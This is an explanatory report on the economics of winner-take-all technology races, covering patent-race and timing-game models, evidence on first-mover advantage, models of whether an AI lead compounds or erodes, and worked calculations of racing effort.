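# Preemption and First-Mover Advantage in Winner-Take-All Technology Races

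## What it means to race for a single prize

A technology race is a contest in which two or more developers work toward the same technology and each one's reward depends on the order in which they arrive. The developers may be drug companies seeking the same patent, or laboratories trying to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody else has. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) compares these contests to athletic races, in which the first to finish wins the largest prize and perhaps the only one, and notes that a firm that finishes second may earn nothing if it cannot work around the winner's patent. A race is *winner-take-all* when the first to arrive gets all or nearly all of the reward.

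Such a reward gives every developer a reason to hurry. A developer may even launch a technology that, without rivals, it would have delayed as too costly or too dangerous. Economists have studied for more than four decades when competition has this effect and how strong it is.

### The gap between first and second

Take two equally able developers, A and B. The first to arrive gets 100 and the second gets 10, in whatever unit one likes. Both will finish sooner or later, so each can count on at least 10, and the competition settles only who gets the other 90. If p stands for A's chance of arriving first, A's expected reward is

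100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p.

An extra percentage point of p is therefore worth 0.9 to A. It would still be worth 0.9 if the prizes were 190 and 100, even though both developers would be far richer, but only 0.3 if the prizes were 100 and 70. The value of getting ahead depends only on the gap between the two prizes.

Now give each developer a choice between its normal pace and a crash programme that costs 20. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one of them runs the crash programme, it wins for certain. The expected payoffs, after costs, are these:

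| | B keeps its normal pace | B runs a crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its normal pace** | A 55, B 55 | A 10, B 80 |
| **A runs a crash programme** | A 80, B 10 | A 35, B 35 |

The crash programme raises A's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever B does. Winning is worth 90 more than coming second, so the programme adds 45 to A's expected prize. That is more than its cost of 20, so A hurries, and B hurries for the same reason. If the second prize were 70 and the first still 100, the programme would add only 15, and both developers would keep their normal pace.

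Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, derived the general rule in a study of pay, partly to explain why a company's president earns so much more than its vice-presidents. Each of two workers in their model produces an output that combines effort and luck. The higher output wins a prize W₁ and the lower one gets W₂. When the two workers are alike, each puts in effort up to the point where

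C′ = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Here C′ is the cost of the last bit of effort, and g(0) is how much that bit raises the chance of winning when the two are level. The prizes affect effort only through the difference between them. Where luck dominates, g(0) is small, so even a large difference produces little effort. The overall size of the prizes determines whether A and B take part at all. Each can expect 55 from an even race, so neither will enter one that costs it more than that.

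In a race already in progress, if A fails to make the breakthrough today, it has usually not lost to B and is still in the race tomorrow. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm near the finish therefore sets its effort by the prize minus the value of still being in the race. If A and B are level, and we ignore costs and delay, still being in the race is worth 55, so a breakthrough today adds 45. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of competition and innovation, states the general principle that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it did not.

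The loser's payoff need not be small, either. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) studies rivals who can license or copy the winner's discovery. The loser may then benefit from losing, and the conventional results about research races may no longer hold.

### The working vocabulary

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Two crash programmes form an equilibrium, because if A went back to its normal pace while B kept hurrying, A's payoff would fall from 35 to 10. Two normal paces do not, because either developer could raise its payoff from 55 to 80 by switching to a crash programme. Yet both developers prefer two normal paces, which give them 55 each, to two crash programmes, which give them 35 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this form to present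 the case for racing toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI system able to do most or all human cognitive work), and then disputes that case.

The same table illustrates *rent dissipation*, the loss of a prize's value through the cost and haste of competing for it. The two crash programmes use up 40 of the 110 that the two prizes are worth together, and leave each developer with the same even chance as before. The developers bear this loss, though customers may still benefit if the product comes sooner. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, are a real example. A firm slower than its rivals risks having them trade against its outdated prices, so each invests in speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey that draws here on work by Budish and colleagues, describes how every firm pays the fixed cost of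 being fast while competition erodes the profits each had hoped to gain from it.

*First-mover advantage* is the extra payoff from arriving first instead of second, which for A and B is 90. Many technologies offer none. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes models in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the others whether it works. Each firm then prefers that another go first, so the race becomes a waiting game.

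Whether to go first also depends on the date. The *leader payoff* is what a developer gets if it moves first at a given date, and the *follower payoff* is what it gets if its rival does. Suppose that a launch costs 70 in month 6 but, as tools improve, only 20 from month 12 onward, and that the second prize is worth 10 after the follower's own costs. The leader payoff is then 30 in month 6 and 80 in month 12, while the follower payoff is 10 on both dates. Without a rival, A would wait for month 12. But if A expects B to launch in month 10, it does better to launch in month 9, before costs have finished falling, than to come second. Acting earlier than one otherwise would, so that a rival does not act first, is called *preemption*.

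Economists who write about patents often use "preemption" differently. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues applied it to a firm whose head start, however slight, makes its rivals give up. Gilbert's survey also covers a monopolist that preempts a newcomer by outspending it for a patent. In both cases the firm keeps a rival out of the contest, which does not require launching a product before it is ready.

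Nobody knows exactly when a discovery or an accident will happen, so models describe both with a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example: a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the chance of the event within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The chance is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk counts only if the event did not happen in an earlier month.

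When the event is a discovery, Grossman and Shapiro call the hazard rate a firm's "speed". If A's rate is 3 percent a month and B's is 1 percent, A has a three-in-four chance of arriving first and an expected reward of 77.5.

### Three meanings of racing

People say that a developer is racing when it spends more, moves sooner, or takes more risk. Developer A can do any one of these without the others. It can double its research staff and keep every test. It can launch in month 9 with its current staff if the tests are already done. Or it can keep its budget and launch date the same and move engineers from testing to making the product more capable.

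Patent-race models focus mainly on how much each firm chooses to spend on research. Higher spending raises the firm's hazard rate of discovery. In the simplest models, firms don't choose a launch date, because the race ends as soon as one succeeds.

In timing games, the technology is already available, its cost falls or its quality rises over time, and each firm decides when to commit. Firms do not necessarily rush. Hoppe's survey opens with the basic oxygen furnace, a steelmaking breakthrough from 1949 that no major American producer adopted until 1964.

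In most models of AI races, developers choose how much risk to take. In *To regulate or not* (2019), they work through a number of development rounds either safely or unsafely. Safe developers pay an extra cost and advance at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and advance faster, and in the basic model the danger they create falls only on themselves. *Against racing to AGI* similarly uses "racing" to mean a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), racing instead means continuing rather than stopping. The two firms in their model advance at the same fixed speed and decide only when to stop, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped.

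These differences limit what any one model can show. Evidence that patent rivals overspend does not show whether they launch too early, and a cap on research budgets would not stop A from skipping its last three months of tests. In Gan's model, each laboratory's safety effort is fixed, and the laboratory chooses only what share of its computing power to devote to research on stronger systems. Speed is dangerous in that model, but no laboratory can get ahead by cutting its tests.

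### How the field developed

The formal study of patent races began with Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Lee and Wilde's reformulation of its model under the same title (1980). Both papers examine how market structure affects the intensity of research when each firm makes a single investment choice. Fudenberg et al. (1983) objected that such contests are not really races, because a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. They let experience accumulate and divided the research into stages. Grossman and Shapiro then let firms vary their effort as they gained or lost the lead.

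In the same period, economists developed timing games, in which firms choose when to act. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm weighs the profit it can make at its rival's expense by adopting first against the money it can save by adopting later. Each firm commits to a date in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole removed that commitment in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Their firms watch and respond to each other, so each must consider that a rival may move just before it does. Work from the early 2000s added uncertainty about the technology's future value, which gives a firm a reason to wait that it must weigh against its reason to preempt.

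Models of AI races followed in the 2010s. Later authors keep returning to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises and extends it. In the 2016 model, each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A lower level improves the team's chance of winning, and the risk of disaster depends on the winner's safety level.

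In 2025 and 2026 economists applied the older tools to the subject again and added a *shared disaster*, a harm that falls on every player, whoever caused it. Tan (2026) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in the traditional literature, a leader whose technology fails loses no more than its own investment. Tan models a game in which players choose when to deploy, a catastrophe would harm all of them, and the second prize is close to zero. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whom Tan discusses, study the earlier choice two players face about whether to race at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a lag between what a firm has built internally and what its rivals can see. Gan compares the pace of competing laboratories with the pace they would keep under a common rule. All of this work is theoretical, and Gan says that the paper's numbers describe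 a scenario and are not estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe.

### What an analyst has to find out

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are racing for a single prize, and A is deciding whether to move early. The decision depends first on how much the winner would gain and how long that advantage would last before the other caught up. Given that advantage, A can ask how hard each will race, which will push harder, and when one of them will move. If a disaster would hurt both, A also has to consider how much risk each will accept and how much safety each will give up for speed. The decision also depends on whether B would stop if A did.

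Theory can answer each of these questions only under assumptions, so the analyst also has to look at how firms, scientists and experimental subjects behave in races, and at what AI developers say and do under competition. Remedies come after that, because the right one depends on what is causing the haste. Narrowing the gap between 100 and 10 addresses a different cause than making B's progress visible to A. A, or a government watching A, can judge whether going first at high risk is rational only after these steps.

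## How to estimate what the first to arrive wins, and for how long

How much the first developer gains over the second depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose the gap of 90 between A's two possible prizes consists of extra income of 3 a month for 30 months. If rivals instead catch up gradually, so that the extra income halves every six months, the same 30 months bring in only about 25. The crash programme then adds less than 13 to A's expected prize instead of 45. Since the programme costs 20, A does better to keep its normal pace. The programme pays for itself only if the extra income takes about 11 months or longer to halve.

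Whether a given prize for arriving first justifies a race therefore depends on how fast the lead wears off. To estimate that, an analyst has to identify what protects the lead and what erodes it.

### What can protect a lead

Business scholars have studied what first movers gain in ordinary product markets, and for how long, since the 1980s. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the early research and named three sources of advantage: technological leadership, scarce assets that the first firm can secure before its rivals, and buyers' costs of switching suppliers.

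A firm can keep a technological lead through learning or patents. Costs usually fall as a firm gains production experience, so one that starts earlier can stay cheaper for as long as its know-how stays private. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) cites surveys in which learning and lead time typically mattered more than patents. Neither learning nor patents give complete protection. In Lieberman's study of 39 chemical industries, learning effects were strong, but process technology spread and late entrants got in anyway.

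Scarce assets include sites, raw materials, suppliers and a place in customers' memory. For an AI developer, advanced chips and electricity are obvious candidates. Skilled staff are harder to hold because they can leave.

Switching costs keep customers with the first product even after a better one appears. Their staff know how to use it, their other software depends on it, or a contract rewards loyalty, as airlines' frequent-flyer programmes do. A later entrant has to offer enough to cover these costs.

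Lieberman and Montgomery later added *network effects*, which exist when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. These don't reliably favour the pioneer. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) describes a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which pioneers survived for less time, on average, where network effects were stronger. Network effects were more favourable for large pioneers and for radically new products. Compatibility also matters. The American broadcaster CBS launched a colour television system that could not receive existing black-and-white programmes, and it failed. Colour television took off only with RCA's compatible system.

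Lieberman and Montgomery advise being suspicious when someone claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism. For developer A, that means tracing the 90 to something that B cannot copy, buy or do without.

### What the second mover gains

Developer B can copy A. In Edwin Mansfield's research, which Lieberman and Montgomery summarise, imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs and had duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. If A spent 40 on development, B might spend 26.

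B also learns from what happens to A. The pioneer has to guess which design will work and what customers want, and often spends money educating those customers. A follower can wait until one design prevails. Sometimes the pioneer's product is ready but the products it depends on are not. In photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, toolmakers who moved first into a new generation did badly when the masks and light-sensitive coatings made by other firms still had technical problems.

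Success can also slow the leader down. The leader owns equipment suited to the old product and may hesitate to launch a new one that would take sales from it. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer and then failed when personal computers took over its market. A new technology often appears while sales of the old one are still growing, so the leader can easily miss the threat.

Followers have become faster, too. Across 46 major product innovations, the average wait before a competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

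### How pioneers have fared

Until the early 1990s, the evidence seemed to show that pioneers had a strong advantage. Most of it came from PIMS, a database in which businesses reported on their own strategies and results. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 29 percent, and almost half were market leaders.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, worried that such data left out pioneers that had failed. They used accounts written as each market emerged, and drew on 450 articles and 125 books. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell a product in a new category. Their study covers about 500 brands in 50 categories, and they analysed 36 of the categories in detail, from chewing gum to video recorders. They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when a category first began to grow.

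| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | 47% | 8% |
| **Average market share** | 10% | 28% |
| **Still led the market** | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, but five years after them in categories that began after the Second World War. In those newer categories, the median pioneer led for only five years, often while sales were still small. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as pioneers of non-durable goods, which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change.

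Picking unlucky pioneers does not explain these results. Twelve of the 36 categories came from a list of brands that had stayed at or near the top for sixty years, and another seven were chosen because each had a famous pioneer. Even in those seven, 29 percent of the pioneers failed.

Earlier studies found much more success partly because PIMS contained only surviving businesses. When Golder and Tellis left the failures out of their own sample, the pioneers' average share rose from 10 to 19 percent, which closes about half the gap with the earlier figures. Self-reporting probably explains much of the rest. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses described themselves as one of the pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. Researchers also misidentified pioneers. One well-known study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years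 earlier.

Early leaders' low failure rate is partly a product of selection, because Golder and Tellis picked out firms that had already succeeded. A firm that chooses to enter late has no guarantee of becoming one of them. The study also measures market share and survival, not profit, and a pioneer that eventually disappeared may have made good money first.

Researchers also disagree about how to define the category, which determines who counts as the pioneer. Golder and Tellis treat 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a later entrant. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, which was a different product. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection. They argue that if categories become narrow enough, every leader is the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against the claim that pioneers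 win. An analysis of a race should define the category by the prize. If the money was in plain-paper copying, 3M arrived first at a different and smaller prize.

Other research confirms that a study's methods strongly affect its results. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), whose work Lieberman and Montgomery review, examined how four design features affected 90 tests for first-mover advantage: using market share as the measure of success, choosing industries where pioneers were likely to do well, ignoring differences in firms' abilities, and leaving out firms that failed. A test with none of these features had an 8 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 99 percent for a test with all four. Leaving out failed firms had no significant effect by itself, which fits poorly with Golder and Tellis's explanation.

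Some first-mover advantages still appear in studies that use better methods. Even in money market funds, which are easy to imitate, first movers averaged 29 percent of the market, second movers 19 percent and third movers 6 percent. The advantage in profit is less durable. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A new generation of technology can end an advantage sooner. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their lead in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. In the same article, Lieberman looks back on the whole field and concludes that first movers on balance do not do well.

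Based on this record, A can sensibly start by assuming that a lead brings a real but temporary gain. Anyone who expects a lasting gain needs a reason to think this technology is different.

### Why an AI lead might grow

People who expect a lasting lead in AI usually point to a feedback loop. In one, a better system attracts more use, and developers learn from that use how to improve it. In another, a developer with better AI uses it to build the next system faster. In a third, a leader that earns more can buy more chips and data centres to train and run more AI.

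None of the product markets above had anything like the second loop. A better razor, for example, does not help invent the next one. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow without further luck or skill on the leader's part.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this idea a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". In this report's terms, the first to hold a decisive capability could gain such an advantage. Bostrom's definition specifies how much power the leader has, but not how the leader gets it or whether rivals could close the gap in time.

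*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses growth economics to address that question. A *decisive economic advantage* exists when an early lead reinforces itself, so that gaps in productivity and income keep widening and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The definition requires neither military superiority nor a wish to dominate.

### How RAND's model works

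The model contains a leading and a following bloc of countries and tracks the gaps between them. The gap in technology is x, the gap in how widely each bloc has deployed AI is z, the gap in hardware is h and the gap in income is y. Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

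x′ = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

z′ = ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

h′ = μy + λ₃h

The three λs show how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap tends to close, as rivals imitate and markets fill up. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research, so the technology gap tends to widen. The other letters connect the gaps. β is the learning that comes from use, ρ is the extra deployment that better technology brings, and μ is the hardware that extra income buys. The τ term limits deployment when the leader lacks the hardware to run everything it wants to. Some versions of the model add a gap in ordinary capital, which grows quickly or slowly in response to productivity.

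If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps close only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. The second condition requires erosion to outweigh feedback. Suppose each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, so that λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, then βρ is 0.81 and the gaps widen anyway. A lead can therefore become decisive even if knowledge leaks and AI does not speed up its own development.

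Scarce hardware slows the leader's deployment, but the leader can also spend its extra income on more hardware. If capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for the gaps to close becomes λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four archetypes. All of them begin with the same six-month head start.

| Archetype | λ₁ | λ₂ and λ₃ | β | ρ | μ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
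| **Scaling wall** | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | The gap closes quickly |
| **Stable gap** | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | The gap persists but stays limited |
| **Development flywheel** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | The gap keeps widening |
| **Intelligence explosion** | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | The gap keeps widening |

The gap is stable only while hardware is scarce. Stability requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed βρ. With scarce hardware, λ₁λ₂ is 0.015 and βρ is 0.010, so the gap holds. With plentiful hardware, the values are about 0.02 and 0.08, so the leader pulls away.

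### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and followed each run for 20 years. In about 21 percent of the runs, the gaps tended to close. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was on course to widen, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

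A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed the chance that the gap would close, which stayed between 20 and 24 percent. The share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap was 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow-moving capital, and 62 percent with a 24-month head start and fast-moving capital.

These percentages depend on the values assumed for λ₁, so they should not be read as the odds of economic domination. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs assumed from the start that a technology gap reinforces itself. Within the ranges used, any positive λ₁ makes the gaps widen. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel alone drove two. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive λ₁ ended in a 100-fold gap, against about 5 percent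 of the others. The result depends overwhelmingly on whether AI speeds up its own development in a way that rivals cannot share.

The evidence on that point is thin. To set the upper limit for λ₁, Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. Half of the improvement counts toward the technology gap, and the leader keeps a quarter of that half after rivals imitate what they can, which gives about 0.5. But the quarter is an assumption, and the share the leader keeps is what is in dispute. The calculation also yields a difference in growth rates, whereas λ₁ multiplies an existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, so 0.5 looks high for a leader with a larger advantage and low for one that is barely ahead.

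Other assumptions push in the same direction. Rivals in the model do not try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if they did, many of the explosive gaps would become very large but finite. The main version of the model also lets AI replace human labour completely, and it leaves out alliances, accidents and loss of control over AI.

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times its own. In *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows its hardware expansion. In *ecosystem containment*, it limits the spread of the leader's AI to other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which a medium or strong version of each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

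| | Denial, medium | Denial, strong | Containment, medium | Containment, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **λ₁ positive** | 6% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| **λ₁ negative** | 68% | 93% | 15% | 19% |

The bottom row is based on only about 80 runs, but the contrast clearly arises because both policies mostly weaken the loops that run through deployment and hardware, and those loops matter little once the technology gap is growing by itself. Acting before the income gap reached five-fold helped in most cases, especially where λ₁ was positive.

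### The case that AI leads leak away

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line and that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals advance too. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's openly released Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's methods.

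Followers can also learn from a system whose maker publishes nothing about it. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has reported campaigns by three Chinese companies that used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Spies could take more than outputs, since a model sits in a networked commercial data centre, which is easier to break into than a secret government site.

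A leader may give away the most valuable information simply by succeeding, because its success resolves uncertainty for its competitors, an effect Montgomery and Lieberman describe. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts toward it. Only four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach and which anyone could download.

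Arbel and Tokson find little to protect a commercial lead either. AI products show few network effects. Many users treat models as interchangeable and switch between them for cost or convenience, and a cheaper or faster model can win customers from a more capable one. As of May 2026, the laboratories were trading places on the public leaderboards from month to month. Arbel and Tokson grant that there are good arguments both for and against any firm finding lasting protection.

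If four months were typical, A's prize would shrink to 12, which is four months of extra income at 3 a month. A crash programme would then cost 20 and add only 6 to A's expected reward.

The four months, however, measure only the gap between public releases, and OpenAI had its system before it released it. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers gives rivals nothing to distil and no proof that a method works. A rival that caught up with o1 also had not necessarily caught up with OpenAI, which kept working in the meantime. A follower that copies each system four months after its release can keep the gap from growing, but it cannot get ahead by copying. Leaderboard rankings show who has the best public model, not who has the most customers, income or computing power, and a few companies can swap places at the top while the whole group pulls away from everyone else.

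Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips. They think those leads rest on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can write down, while advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. They add that America's lead before o1 rested largely on computing power. Computing power seems to be the part of an AI lead that most resembles lithography, and Sytsma's reinvestment loop would strengthen it.

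On self-improving AI, Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, while technologies normally run into diminishing returns. They expect the final limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where America's competitors may be stronger. The requirement is stricter in Sytsma's model. If both sides double their capability every year and one is four months ahead, it stays four months ahead, and its technology stays 1.26 times as good, for as long as the doubling continues. The ratio grows only if the leader also improves at a faster rate. So for AI's help with AI research to widen the lead, the leader has to keep getting more of that help than its rivals do.

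A short lead, such as four months, may be worth little in the market, but it could still matter a great deal if the leader has a capability that can permanently stop a rival within that time.

### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years the United States alone had the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon yet built, but it did not turn that lead into lasting dominance. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, at the end of a wartime race, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

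The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The American arsenal was small at first, with about a dozen bombs in mid-1947. The monopoly also did little to slow the Soviet programme. Spies had passed on the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb followed closely, and the attacks on Japan had proved that such a weapon worked. The Americans also overestimated their lead. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, US intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

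In Sytsma's terms, the bomb had no strong feedback loop. It earned no income to reinvest, and owning one did not make the next generation of weapons much easier to design. To make its monopoly permanent, the United States would have had to destroy the Soviet programme or force Moscow to give it up, and it did neither. Arbel and Tokson make the same point about AI, arguing that a military lead lasts only until the rival catches up, unless the leader uses conquest or credible threats to keep it.

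The comparison with the bomb has limits. An AI system that greatly speeds up research would have the feedback loop that the bomb lacked. A lead in AI might also be far shorter than four years, leaving its holder less time to decide what to do with it. But in both cases, even an enormous capability can give only a temporary lead, and the leader may realize later than its rivals how soon that lead will end.

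### Signs that a lead is compounding or eroding

Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback as well as the size of the lead, because a large gap may be closing and a small one may be about to grow. The table uses the evidence above to list observations that A, or a government watching A, could make. The second row deserves the most weight because it bears on λ₁, the value that determined the outcome of most of the simulations. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, because it concerns how laboratories use systems they may not have released.

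| What to observe | The lead is compounding if | The lead is eroding if |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to catch up** | Rivals need longer to match each new system | Rivals match each new system sooner |
| **AI in research** | The leader's own systems speed up its research more than rivals' systems speed up theirs | Rivals get a similar boost from public, copied or home-built systems |
| **Learning from use** | Data from users improve the system in ways that rivals cannot reproduce | Rivals with far fewer users reach the same quality |
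| **Customers** | Customers stay when a rival offers something better or cheaper | Customers move within weeks |
| **Hardware** | The leader's share of new chips and electricity rises with its income | Rivals can finance and obtain similar capacity |
| **Secrecy** | Methods, models and key staff stay inside the leading laboratory | Papers, distillation, departing staff or theft carry them out |
| **The next advance** | It builds on what the leader already owns | It makes the leader's equipment or experience less useful |

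## How to calculate how hard rivals will race, and who will push hardest

Once A has estimated the two prizes, it must decide how much effort the gap between them justifies. The crash programme allowed only two speeds, but real developers can choose from a range. Extra effort makes an early discovery more likely, though not certain. The first models of patent races covered the choice of effort but not the release date.

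### The effort calculation

Loury modeled discovery as random, with spending making it more likely. Lee and Wilde did the same, as did Dasgupta and Stiglitz in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980). In these models, each developer chooses a hazard rate of discovery, h, at the start and keeps it until somebody succeeds. A developer working alone at a rate of 0.25 a year would wait four years on average. When two developers work independently, their rates add, so the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(h_A + h_B) years, and A's chance of being first is h_A/(h_A + h_B).

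Suppose that a rate of h costs 100h² a year. A rate of 0.1 then costs 1 a year and a rate of 0.2 costs 4, so doubling the speed quadruples the bill. Both developers pay until one of them makes the discovery, when the winner receives 100 and the loser 10. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year. A's expected payoff, which is Lee and Wilde's formula with a second prize added, is

V_A = (100h_A + 10h_B − 100h_A²) / (0.1 + h_A + h_B).

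The top line is what A can expect per year while the race lasts. It multiplies the 100 A receives if it wins and the 10 it receives if B wins by the yearly chance of each, adds the results, and subtracts A's yearly costs. The bottom line converts this yearly amount into a total, allowing for the chance that the race ends and for A's discounting.

A should raise its speed until the last bit costs as much as it brings in. The cost of that last bit is 200h_A. The benefit is 100 − V_A, the prize minus the value of still being in the race. B makes the same calculation. When both choose the same rate, the condition 200h = 100 − V becomes

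300h² − 70h − 10 = 0,

which gives h = 0.333. Each developer spends about 11 a year, the average wait is 1.5 years, and each one's position at the start is worth 33.

Now suppose that A and B choose their speeds together to maximise their joint value, W. A discovery then brings the pair 110 but ends a race worth W to them, so the condition is 200h = 110 − W. This gives h = 0.190, a little over half the speed when they compete. The table also shows what happens if each developer again maximises its own value, but both receive 55 whoever makes the discovery.

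| | Prizes of 100 and 10, chosen separately | Chosen jointly | 55 each, chosen separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard rate of each** | 0.333 | 0.190 | 0.106 |
| **Yearly cost of each** | 11.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| **Average wait** | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| **Joint value** | 67 | 72 | 68 |

### Why the split of the prize matters

If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 10, B's position is worth 33 until A makes the discovery and 10 afterwards. A has no reason to count B's loss of 23, so it pushes too hard. If each gets 55, B's position is worth 34 until A makes the discovery and 55 afterwards. A has no reason to count B's gain of 21 either, so it leaves too much of the work to B.

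Developers therefore overinvest when the prize is split so unequally that the second prize is worth less than still being in the race, because each one's success then hurts the other. With a more equal split, where the second prize is worth more than still being in the race, they free-ride and both go too slowly. In the example, the two developers would choose the joint optimum of their own accord if the 110 were split into about 74 and 36. An equal split would leave them with 68, hardly better than the 67 they get from racing.

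Equal prizes cause free-riding here because B gets its 55 even if it does nothing. They need not do so if each competitor has to earn its share. In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) study which prizes draw the most effort when competitors must reach a minimum standard to receive anything, and apply their results to Loury's patent race among other models. One big prize for the best performer draws the most effort when extreme luck is rare, as with a normal distribution. If extreme luck is common enough, it is better to give equal prizes to everyone who reaches the standard, even though this removes the competition between them.

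"Too fast" in the example means too fast for A and B. If the discovery also benefits customers, a faster pace may be better for society. The racing speed of 0.333 would be exactly right for society if outsiders gained 179 from the discovery, on top of the developers' 110. If outsiders gained less, the race would be too fast for society too, and if the technology harmed them, the best speed would be below 0.190. Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal. Dasgupta and Stiglitz conclude more cautiously that competition in research speeds up innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level".

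### How much luck there is

By racing, A and B lose only 5 of the 72 they could have had. They spend more, but they also get the prizes sooner. They would lose far more if spending alone decided who won.

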